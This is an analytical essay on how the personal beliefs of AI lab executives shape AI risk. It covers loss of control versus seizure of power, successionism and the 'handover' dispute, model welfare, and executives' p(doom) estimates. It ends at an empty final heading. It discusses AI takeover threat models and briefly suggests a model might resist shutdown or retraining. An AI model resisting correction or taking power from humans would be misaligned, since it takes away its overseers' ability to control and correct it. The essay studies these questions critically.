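# How the Personal Beliefs of AI Executives Affect AI Risk and Its Forecasts

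## Which executives decide, and how a belief could change AI risk

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. Only a handful exist, nearly all American or Chinese. At each one, a very small group decides how soon the next model comes out, how long staff test it first and who can use it. Some of these people have said AI could kill everyone, while others have said the biggest risk could be missing out. If such beliefs affect what the companies do, the danger from AI depends partly on who holds these few jobs, and anyone estimating that danger has to account for this.

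Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and superintelligence means AI that goes far beyond them. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns one of the labs, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than the smartest human was a few years off, and that AI smarter than all humans combined would come around 2029 or 2030, according to Pillay's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. Daily Maverick's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that President Trump wants people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In this newer and much weaker sense, the word covers any AI.

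Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when nobody is checking and even once the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. Alignment gets harder if AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, because new systems could then arrive faster than humans can examine them.

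An AI risk forecast is a probability attached to a bad outcome, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, ideally with a date, though often there is none. Pillay reports that Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the lab Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10%. Without a time limit, it is hard to tell how far apart the two men are. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, dismissed Hubinger's figure as "not really a helpful frame". Any such number depends on how hard alignment is, how soon dangerous systems arrive, what governments do, and who is running the labs at the time, so a forecaster who says 10% has assumed something about those people, perhaps without noticing.

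### Loss of control and seizure of power

Loss of control, also called AI takeover, means that AI systems gain decisive power against the wishes of the humans who built them. Seizure of power means that the systems work as intended, and the people who control them use them to dominate everyone else. Those people might be an executive, a faction inside a lab, or a government that has taken over a lab. Forecasters also count harm done by outsiders, for instance with biological weapons. Executives affect that risk mostly by deciding who can access the systems.

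The distinction between loss of control and seizure of power matters because a remedy for the first can make the second easier. Good alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely, but an aspiring dictator also needs an AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Executives contribute to a loss of control through carelessness or mistakes, but an executive may seize power deliberately, and then their ambition matters more than their opinion about how hard alignment is.

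Some executives describe their choices as a trade between dangers of this kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife", because humanity may lose control if he builds too fast and authoritarian countries could win if he builds too slowly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worries about concentrated control. In January 2025 he said he rather liked the theory that AI is "only God" when a single company or government controls it, and he concluded that AI should be spread about evenly (Pillay quotes both men). If Zuckerberg is right, wide distribution protects against a seizure of power. It would also make a badly aligned model very hard to recall.

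### Who holds the posts in December 2026

Lists of AI leaders go out of date quickly, and several that still circulate are wrong about Google and about Musk's company.

- OpenAI: Sam Altman is chief executive. Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, gave him that title on December 1.
- Anthropic: Dario Amodei is chief executive, as Herrera reported in September.
- Google: Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company Alphabet, and announced a reshuffle of the AI lab Google DeepMind in August in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu is the lab's senior vice president.
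- SpaceX: Elon Musk is chief executive. The AI unit is the former xAI, which merged with SpaceX early in the year and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI.
- Meta: Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive. Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer and heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reported in late November.
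- Microsoft: Satya Nadella is chief executive. Pillay gives him that title, and Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, had him pressing the case in June for treating AI agents like employees. Mustafa Suleyman is chief executive of the Microsoft AI division. Ali Farhadi leads the company's Superintelligence team, according to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*.
- DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng is founder and chief executive of this Chinese lab, as Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported in June.

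An AI company's best-known executive does not always make its decisions. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He said that stepping back from daily operations would let him concentrate on the broader development of AGI (*Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu now oversees frontier research and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Rediff's *Alphabet Realigns AI Leadership To Accelerate AGI Development* (2026). For forecasting how long Google will test its next model, Kavukcuoglu's views are probably more useful than Hassabis's, but far less has been published about Kavukcuoglu's. How secure each of these executives is in their post depends on voting shares and boards as well as titles.

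### From a belief to a risk

For an executive's belief to change AI risk, it must lead to a decision that changes the company's strategy, and the new strategy must make a catastrophe more or less likely.

Meta illustrates most of the links between an executive's beliefs and AI risk. In 2025 Zuckerberg became convinced that Wang, then running the data company Scale AI, should lead a push for superintelligence. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that, by both men's account, the new lab grew out of a single phone call. Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put Wang in charge of the lab. Lichtenberg reports that the low end of Meta's guidance for 2026 capital expenditure then rose from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

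One man's conviction has so far led to an enormous quantity of hardware. Its effect on AI risk is harder to say, because data centres can serve customers or run AI that does AI research. Wang wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of recursive self-improvement without constraints. After the post caused an uproar, he added that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever", citing Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to customers rather than to AI that improves itself.

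Zuckerberg's position on computing power bears directly on loss of control if Meta acts on it. Meta's delay is weaker evidence, because labs also postpone models when the models are not good enough or key people have left. Nolan lists model delays among the troubles that preceded the reshuffle at Google DeepMind. Attributing Meta's delay to a belief about danger would require knowing what the company was waiting for.

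Executives' beliefs can affect AI risk through how labs train their models, as well as through speed and spending. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman holds that AIs are not conscious, and argues that the way Anthropic trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control. In this case, a belief about machine minds affects how engineers train a model, which affects how the model behaves and whether people can still correct it. For this reason alone, two equally capable systems released on the same day could pose different risks.

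An executive's beliefs can also affect AI risk through competitors. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Musk reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Whatever he meant by the joke, if Musk decided to rent out more capacity, or to stop renting it out, he would change how fast competitors' models improve.

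### Four conditions for a belief to matter

The executive effect is the difference between what a frontier lab does under its present chief executive and what it would do under the replacement, the person most likely to get the job if the chief executive left tomorrow. A belief produces an executive effect on AI risk only if four conditions all hold.

A hypothetical example shows how each can fail. A lab's chief executive thinks the next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and wants to test it for six months instead of the company's usual six weeks.

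1. The belief differs from the replacement's. Suppose the deputy came up through the same safety team and also wants six months. The chief executive resigns, the deputy moves into the office, and the testing carries on as before. The belief matters a good deal to the world, but it makes no difference which of the two is in charge.

2. The leader has discretion, meaning a range of choices that no board, staff, investors, rivals or state will block. Suppose the board has promised investors a launch in March and will not move the date. Staff test for six weeks. The chief executive gives some worried interviews.

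3. The decision affects the risk. Suppose the lab does hold back the public release for six months, but all that time the same model works inside the company, writing the code for its successor. If the danger lies in that internal work, the delay protects nobody.

4. Rivals do not cancel the effect. Suppose two competitors have models just as capable and release them in the first month of the delay. Customers switch, and the world meets the same abilities on nearly the same date, from companies that tested less.

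Real cases are rarely so simple. A leader who wants a six-month delay may get only three, or rivals may offset half of the delay. Rivals may also slow down themselves, which increases the effect. Within a few days of each other in September 2026, Amodei published a plan to slow AI development, Altman hinted at a joint effort among the labs, and Suleyman issued a code of conduct for Microsoft but declined to say whether the company would join any pact. Herrera, who reports these events, notes that nobody had explained what a pause would involve or who would monitor it.

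The first condition depends on how an executive's beliefs differ from those of a likely replacement, who usually comes from inside the company or from a short list its board would accept, and may think much as the present leader does. Comparing leaders of different companies can make the difference appear larger. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, while Nadella said that same year that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, but Nadella is not a likely successor to Amodei at Anthropic. Google has now replaced Hassabis with Kavukcuoglu, but the lab was also restructuring after delays and departures, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing the leader.

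### What executives say and what they believe

To use any of this, a forecaster has to know what an executive believes, and most of the evidence is what executives say in public. They are usually speaking to several audiences at once, including investors, researchers the lab hopes to hire or keep, officials who might regulate it, and lawyers who might later quote them in court.

At the start of December, Altman said at a conference held by Amazon's cloud-computing business that the models OpenAI is preparing next will be more intelligent than anything else people have ever come across, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He may well believe this, but he would have had good reason to say it to that audience even if he only thought it likely.

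Executives' public statements also reach their staff. Amodei's plan to slow down appeared days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The plan fits what Amodei has long said, since he had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, but a lab might also publish such a plan to stop more researchers from leaving. The motive can be clearer when the audience is a government. Musk's announcement of the name SpaceXSI followed the president's campaign for the term "super intelligence", and is poor evidence of what Musk thinks about superintelligence.

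These pressures do not all push in the same direction, so a forecaster cannot simply discount every statement by a fixed amount. Claims that AI will be enormously powerful attract capital and talent. Executives who warn of enormous danger may attract safety-minded recruits and sympathetic regulators, but they may also give plaintiffs evidence, so company lawyers have a reason to tone the warnings down. Executives also change what they say. Okemwa reported that in June Suleyman went back on an earlier claim about AI replacing white-collar workers, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether he had changed his mind or only what he was willing to say in public.

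Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Pillay that public idealism is often disconnected from the "hard-nosed business logic" behind decisions. She was referring to teams that skip steps to launch before a competitor. Altman has since said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). This claim can be checked, because if it is true, OpenAI will at some point give up revenue or a lead that it could have kept.

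Habits kept up over years are better evidence of what an executive believes than a single speech. VandeHei (2026), summarising a book by the journalist Kevin Roose in *How to think about the AI gods*, writes that Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the making of the atomic bomb. He also writes that Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped start the American bomb project and then fought to restrain the bomb's use. Someone who does that probably believes he is building something terrible that others would build first if he didn't. VandeHei also reports that many former colleagues of Altman complain that he tells different people different things. If they are right, Altman's public statements deserve less weight than Amodei's, whether they stress the danger of AI or play it down.

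Admissions that embarrass the speaker are also more credible. Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. An executive would not choose to tell shareholders this, though Musk may have said it to motivate his new employees.

Leaks are often weak evidence of what an executive believes. In July, a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting spread on Chinese social media. In it, Liang Wenfeng repeatedly described "restraint" as central to DeepSeek's vision. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, points out that the company has not confirmed the transcript is genuine. The people in the meeting were also potential investors, so even an accurate transcript would record a pitch.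 Liang's subsequent investment is more informative. According to Jiang's sources, he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into a funding round of roughly 50 billion, after telling investors that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent. He would be unlikely to do that if he doubted that AGI was coming, although the money also kept him in control of his company, which founders tend to want whatever they believe about AGI.

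## Beliefs about whether AI should succeed or overrule humans

### The quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk fell out over whether it would be bad for machines to supersede people. Musk gave his side under oath on April 28, 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said Page had predicted an AI utopia and, when Musk worried about the risks, had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk told the court that this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026).

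Page probably did say what Musk claims he said. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described the argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, seven years before Musk sued. Tegmark recalls that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, a line Landymore quotes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In the book, Page also makes the charge of speciesism and says that things will almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Neither man's account has Page hoping that humans die out. Tegmark was not a neutral witness, since Musk gave $10 million to his Future of Life Institute in the year of the quarrel. Page appears never to have answered either man in public.

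It is unclear whether the insult led to OpenAI. Even on Musk's account, the remark mattered because of who said it, since it made him worry about Google's lead in AI, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. Musk also wanted power for himself. By 2017 he was seeking majority control of OpenAI and the job of chief executive, and he left the next year with neither. When he told the story of the insult, he owned a competing lab and was asking for more than $150 billion in damages. On his third day of testimony the judge cut off his warnings about extinction as outside the case, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), so the court had little reason to establish how much that fear had motivated him.

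Musk's fear may still have been sincere, since someone who believes a rival would willingly let machines take over has a strong reason to want control himself. Page's view was probably part of why Musk lent his name and contributed at least $38 million to a project that Sam Altman had his own reasons to start. It is much less clear whether Altman could have started it without Musk.

Musk's position seems to have drifted since. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence reaching other stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026) that Musk also still predicts superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", though he backs brain implants to help people keep up. He may predict this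 without welcoming it, but a forecaster who relied on his 2015 views would probably misjudge him now.

### The case for successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. What makes a being matter is some capacity it has, such as consciousness, intelligence or creativity. Its species does not count, and neither does the material it is made of.
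2. AI systems could one day have far more of that capacity than humans do.
3. A future that belonged to such systems could therefore be better than one that humans kept for themselves.
4. So humans should not insist on staying in charge, or perhaps even on staying.

The most distinguished advocate of letting AI succeed humanity is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Landymore quotes him comparing AI to a child and asking what parent would want a button that turns the child off for doing the wrong thing. Sutton does not consider humanity sacred, and he thinks it "would be OK" for something else to take over if humans really were holding the universe back. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, says the purpose of AI development should be to create a "worthy successor", and he mocks the idea that moral value will always belong to creatures with opposable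 thumbs.

Sutton's second argument is a prediction, and it leaves open whether the outcome would be good. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single body can act for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, and that they will not stop at the human level. He concluded that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power in time. People who accept this prediction often talk as if they had also accepted his first argument.

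One objection to step 2 is that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system experiences anything. If it does not, a galaxy full of brilliant machines might contain no one for whom anything goes well or badly, and handing it over to them would be a complete waste. Step 1 also has problems. Complexity, for example, is a poor stand-in for value because the most complex thing possible is random noise. A successionist can reply that no formula is necessary, because a wise and kind AI might clearly be a better heir than most of us.

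Other critics grant the first three steps and reject the fourth. They argue that humanity may want its own line to continue without proving that it is the best one, just as parents may care about their own children without proving that they are the best children available. Successionists answer that people living ten thousand years from now may have no more in common with us than an AI would. They may be right, but their answer doesn't address the interests of people alive today, whom an AI would have to kill or push aside. Sutton's analogy also fails here, because parents decide for their own family and don't usually expect their child to harm people outside it.

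Successionism is also a weak justification for haste. Most systems a lab might produce by accident would fail Faggella's test of worthiness, so a consistent successionist should want careful work and extensive testing. The worrying successionists are those who ignore that test. An executive who considers human extinction acceptable will tolerate a higher chance of it.

### Who holds it, and with what authority

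Few people at the labs profess successionism, and Sutton, who does, does not run a frontier lab. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, said believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Landymore, who reported the remark, does not name them. After three weeks in San Francisco, the writer Teslo had overheard people say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but still thought the view was uncommon.

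Page is the exception, if he still believes what he reportedly believed in 2015. He no longer manages Google, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. No known decision by Google reflects that belief. Page's voting power and an argument at a party are most of the public evidence that a successionist could direct a frontier lab.

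Michael Druggan, an employee at Musk's lab xAI, wrote on X that humanity could "pass the torch" to a more intelligent species. When another user said they would prefer their child to live, he replied "Selfish tbh". Druggan has also said that in his ideal future humans live peacefully alongside superintelligence, which he considers valuable enough to be worth the risk. He left xAI in the summer of 2025, and Musk attributed his departure to "philosophical disagreements". A quieter employee with the same opinions would presumably have kept the job, so what lab staff post under their own names is unlikely to show how common successionism is.

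### Handover

Handover is the deliberate transfer of important decisions from humans to AI systems. It differs from an AI takeover because humans agree to it. Humans also survive it, perhaps in great comfort. A person can favour handover and still find successionism monstrous.

A person can also expect a handover to AI without favouring it. An employee of a big AI lab told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was at least better than everyone dying. By contrast, Teslo reads the blogger Scott Alexander as favouring a version in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

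Most real proposals are milder, and they differ mainly in whether humans can reverse the decision. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can switch to another system next year, but a country that lets AI run its economy for a generation may have nobody left who knows how to take over again, even if it has the legal right to. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science without anyone having decided to give them up.

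Nobody has good figures on how many people in the industry favour handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it, and that the share is higher inside AI companies. This estimate is one newcomer's impression and could be badly wrong.

### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made the argument public. In an October lecture at Harvard, he attacked a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will eventually run companies and governments. He said that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and that he despised it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his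 main evidence, which is that anyone who had heard of today's AI abilities five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about the pace so far, but it is little evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, people may have to give up much of liberalism.

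OpenAI published Dean Ball's lecture *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on November 18, with a note at the top that the views were his own. They may still have influence inside the company, because Ball's role was to include work on its frontier policy and internal governance, as he said when he joined, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference. Altman also said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control", this was "a terrible sales pitch", and Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

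Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills did in her Axios report of November 25. Her sources said it was a common view inside the company that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. They also described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. The reasoning starts with driverless cars. Once statistics show that a machine drives more safely than a person, more people die if humans insist on driving. If AI also becomes better at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide starts to look unethical. Mills also cited a slide, made public through litigation, on which someone at Anthropic described the better future the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

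The slide is weak evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traces it to a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy, doubts that the company fully approved it, and notes that Amodei was not the speaker. The phrase is also confused, because researchers say an AI is "in a box" when they have cut it off from the outside world, which is hard to reconcile with ruling a utopia. What the staff told Mills is better evidence, though they spoke anonymously. Mowshowitz suspects that the "top AI executives" in Mills's story were largely repeating OpenAI's position. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly disavowed the silent consensus.

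Amodei's earlier remarks, which Mills collected, support the charge to very different degrees.

- In February 2026 he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This is an endorsement, but of handing over certain kinds of task.
- The same month he argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first.
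- In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. The Straits Times prints this without its setting, and it sounds like a forecast about government. According to Mills, he was talking about academic research, where an AI might take the professor's place and direct the graduate students.
- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. This comes closest to a handover of government, since much of politics is about who gets what. He offered it as one possibility, and said the AI's judgments could derive from human values.

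He has also said there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than the AI would, which no one who fully supported handing control to AI would say.

Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing government to AI would be "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used. He distinguished this from letting AI finish a particular job, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which his views were mixed. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) lists limits he would accept, including limits on how independently AI builds the next AI. He then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports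 his complaint that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who rarely agrees with Anthropic, sided with him against the slogans.

Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams does not believe the reply. He argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. The texts above better support Mowshowitz's view of what Amodei wants, though an explanation of the 2024 essay would have helped.

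Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a truly democratic process would start by asking whether to build such AI at all. Amodei has said that he would accept "some kind of joint governance" by a group of democracies, and that this would take years. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, Anthropic's own people will make the decisions until democratic oversight is in place.

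His distinction between governing and doing a job is also hard to maintain. If AI writes the software, designs the drugs and drafts the advice that ministers read, people have given up a good deal of control without voting on it. Anthropic's rivals have the same problem. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations "converge to bringing it about faster" whatever they set out to do. Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control with the help of AI monitoring, but thinks the current path will not achieve this. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, concludes that every lab's plan for superintelligence either leads to handover or is at least as bad in some other way, and that the only real alternative is not to build it. The executives seem to disagree more about what to admit than about what they want.

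The staff's views may matter more than Amodei's when judging how executives' beliefs affect AI risk. He leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). If employees got their enthusiasm for handover from him, his denial is hard to reconcile with what he has taught them. If they already had it when they joined, a replacement promoted from inside might be keener on handover than he is, and removing Amodei would make handover more likely.

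### Whether AI systems can be wronged

Anthropic has already turned one belief about the standing of AI into a written rule. On October 8, 2026, it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective November 12. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. The rule still makes sense because it barely restricts ordinary users and, if the models can suffer, it prevents some of that suffering.

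Suleyman's fear that Anthropic's training will make AI impossible to control comes from the same disagreement about machine minds. In December he called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since a model that has learned that its welfare matters might resist being shut down or retrained. But it is an objection to how Anthropic trains Claude, not to a rule about what customers may type. Anthropic's defenders could answer that if models develop something like interests, training them to deny it would teach them to hide things.

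Believing that AI has moral status, or that it doesn't, does not commit someone to a view on whether AI should take over from humans. Most people think it is wrong to torment a dog, but they don't think dogs should govern. The driverless-car argument works just as well if the car feels nothing. Successionism does depend heavily on moral status, because a successor that experiences nothing would be a poor replacement for eight billion people who do.

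### Which company decisions these beliefs explain

Anthropic's cruelty rule is the clearest case, because it would make little sense at a company that was certain its models felt nothing. The rule is harder to attribute to Amodei personally. Anthropic had employed people to study the welfare of its models well before the rule, and a successor from inside the company might have approved it too. Suleyman almost certainly would not have, but he is not a likely successor. Druggan's departure from xAI can be traced to one man's opinion, if Musk gave the true reason, but it is unlikely to have changed anything the company built.

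Using AI to build AI is the delegation that matters most for loss of control, and beliefs about handover explain very little of it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, said that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. OpenAI, whose chief executive calls handover a terrible idea, announced in 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. The two companies say opposite things about handover, but both are handing over this work, most likely because it is faster.

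Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have since proposed that labs agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If OpenAI kept to such a limit while a competitor exceeded it, that would be strong evidence that Altman means what he says about human control. So far OpenAI has not given up anything for the proposal. There is no public evidence that any lab has rushed a release or cut its testing because an executive held the successionist view that AI deserves to replace us.

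## How much risk an executive accepts, and what happens when several decide

Several executives at frontier labs are building AI that they say might destroy humanity, though almost no executive at these labs says AI should replace humanity. Whether building it makes sense depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and on their risk tolerance, the chance of catastrophe they will accept in return for expected benefits. Executives discuss the likelihood fairly often but almost never state their risk tolerance, so a forecaster has to infer it from what they do.

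### What the executives say the odds are

People in the industry call this kind of estimate p(doom), short for probability of doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Scribner and Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, both put Amodei's figure at 10–25%, but neither says when he gave it. Amodei gave the same range in a 2023 podcast interview for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, so the figure may be three years old.

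Most of the evidence for Musk's current view is secondhand. Senator Ted Cruz says Musk told him the risk was 10–20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). In July *The Economist* asked Musk whether he still put the chance of killer robots ending civilisation in that range. He did not deny the danger, according to a Chinese report, Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026). According to its headline, he told people not to press stop and to enjoy the ride.

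Altman and Hassabis avoid numbers. When a reporter in Washington pressed Altman for one, he replied that anyone who could give it must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Hassabis has warned that recent hacks by AI agents are only the start (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, 2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, unusually, has set a deadline, in a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). Hubinger is not a chief executive, but the table includes him and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for comparison.

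| Who | Latest statement | Date | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | In use since 2023 | A catastrophic outcome, no deadline | Scribner |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Did not deny the danger when asked about 10–20% | July 2026 | The end of human civilisation, no deadline | Sina |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Very low", no number | July 2026 | AI wiping out humanity | TMZ |
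| Demis Hassabis, Google | Critical disruption possible, no number | October 2026 | Attacks by AI agents if security does not improve | The News International |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Humanity could lose control "at some point", no number | April 2023 | Loss of control | *60 Minutes* interview |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of a takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | 2016 | AI takeover | His own interview |
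| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | Shendruk |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | August 2026 | "Doom", not further defined | Scribner |

The missing deadlines matter because the yearly risk depends on how many years a percentage covers. A chance P spread evenly over T years is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) per year. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year. If Musk's upper figure of 20% also covers a decade, his yearly risk is about 2.2%, about twice Hubinger's. If it covers a century, it is about 0.2%, a fifth of Hubinger's. Deadlines also change as people repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gives the date as 2030.

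Shendruk mainly objects that these figures are not based on data and sound more scientific than they are. Hinton agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess". That is a good reason not to treat the figures as measurements of the danger. They are still evidence about the executives who give them, because executives act on their guesses even when those guesses are poor.

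The statement on AI extinction risk that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. Its single sentence ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability and included no request to stop building anything, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 50%.

### From an estimate to a tolerance

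Let B be the benefit if powerful AI goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and p the chance of catastrophe. If only one company in the world could build it, building would be worth

B(1 − p) − Lp

compared with not having the technology. This is positive when p is below B/(B + L). Someone who thinks catastrophe would be ten times as bad as success would be good should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 in 11, or about 9%. A sole builder who went ahead at 25%, the top of Amodei's range, would have to think catastrophe no more than three times as bad as success is good. If catastrophe means everyone dying, few people would agree.

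Amodei puts the benefits very high, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. This is a serious argument for building AI at some point, but a much weaker one for building it quickly. If a lab waits two years, the people who die in those two years miss the cure, but everyone after them still gets it. In a decision about speed, B should therefore include only the benefits lost to delay.

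Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would have no problem defying his investors if he had to pause or stop. Taken literally, this means he accepts no risk, and he would have to stop today because he thinks the risk is "very low" but not zero. He presumably means that he would stop if the risk became large, but he has not said how large. Musk's advice to enjoy the ride suggests that he tolerates a high risk. Yet by mid-September Musk, Altman and Amodei were all calling for a slowdown, according to *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026).

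### "Someone will build it anyway"

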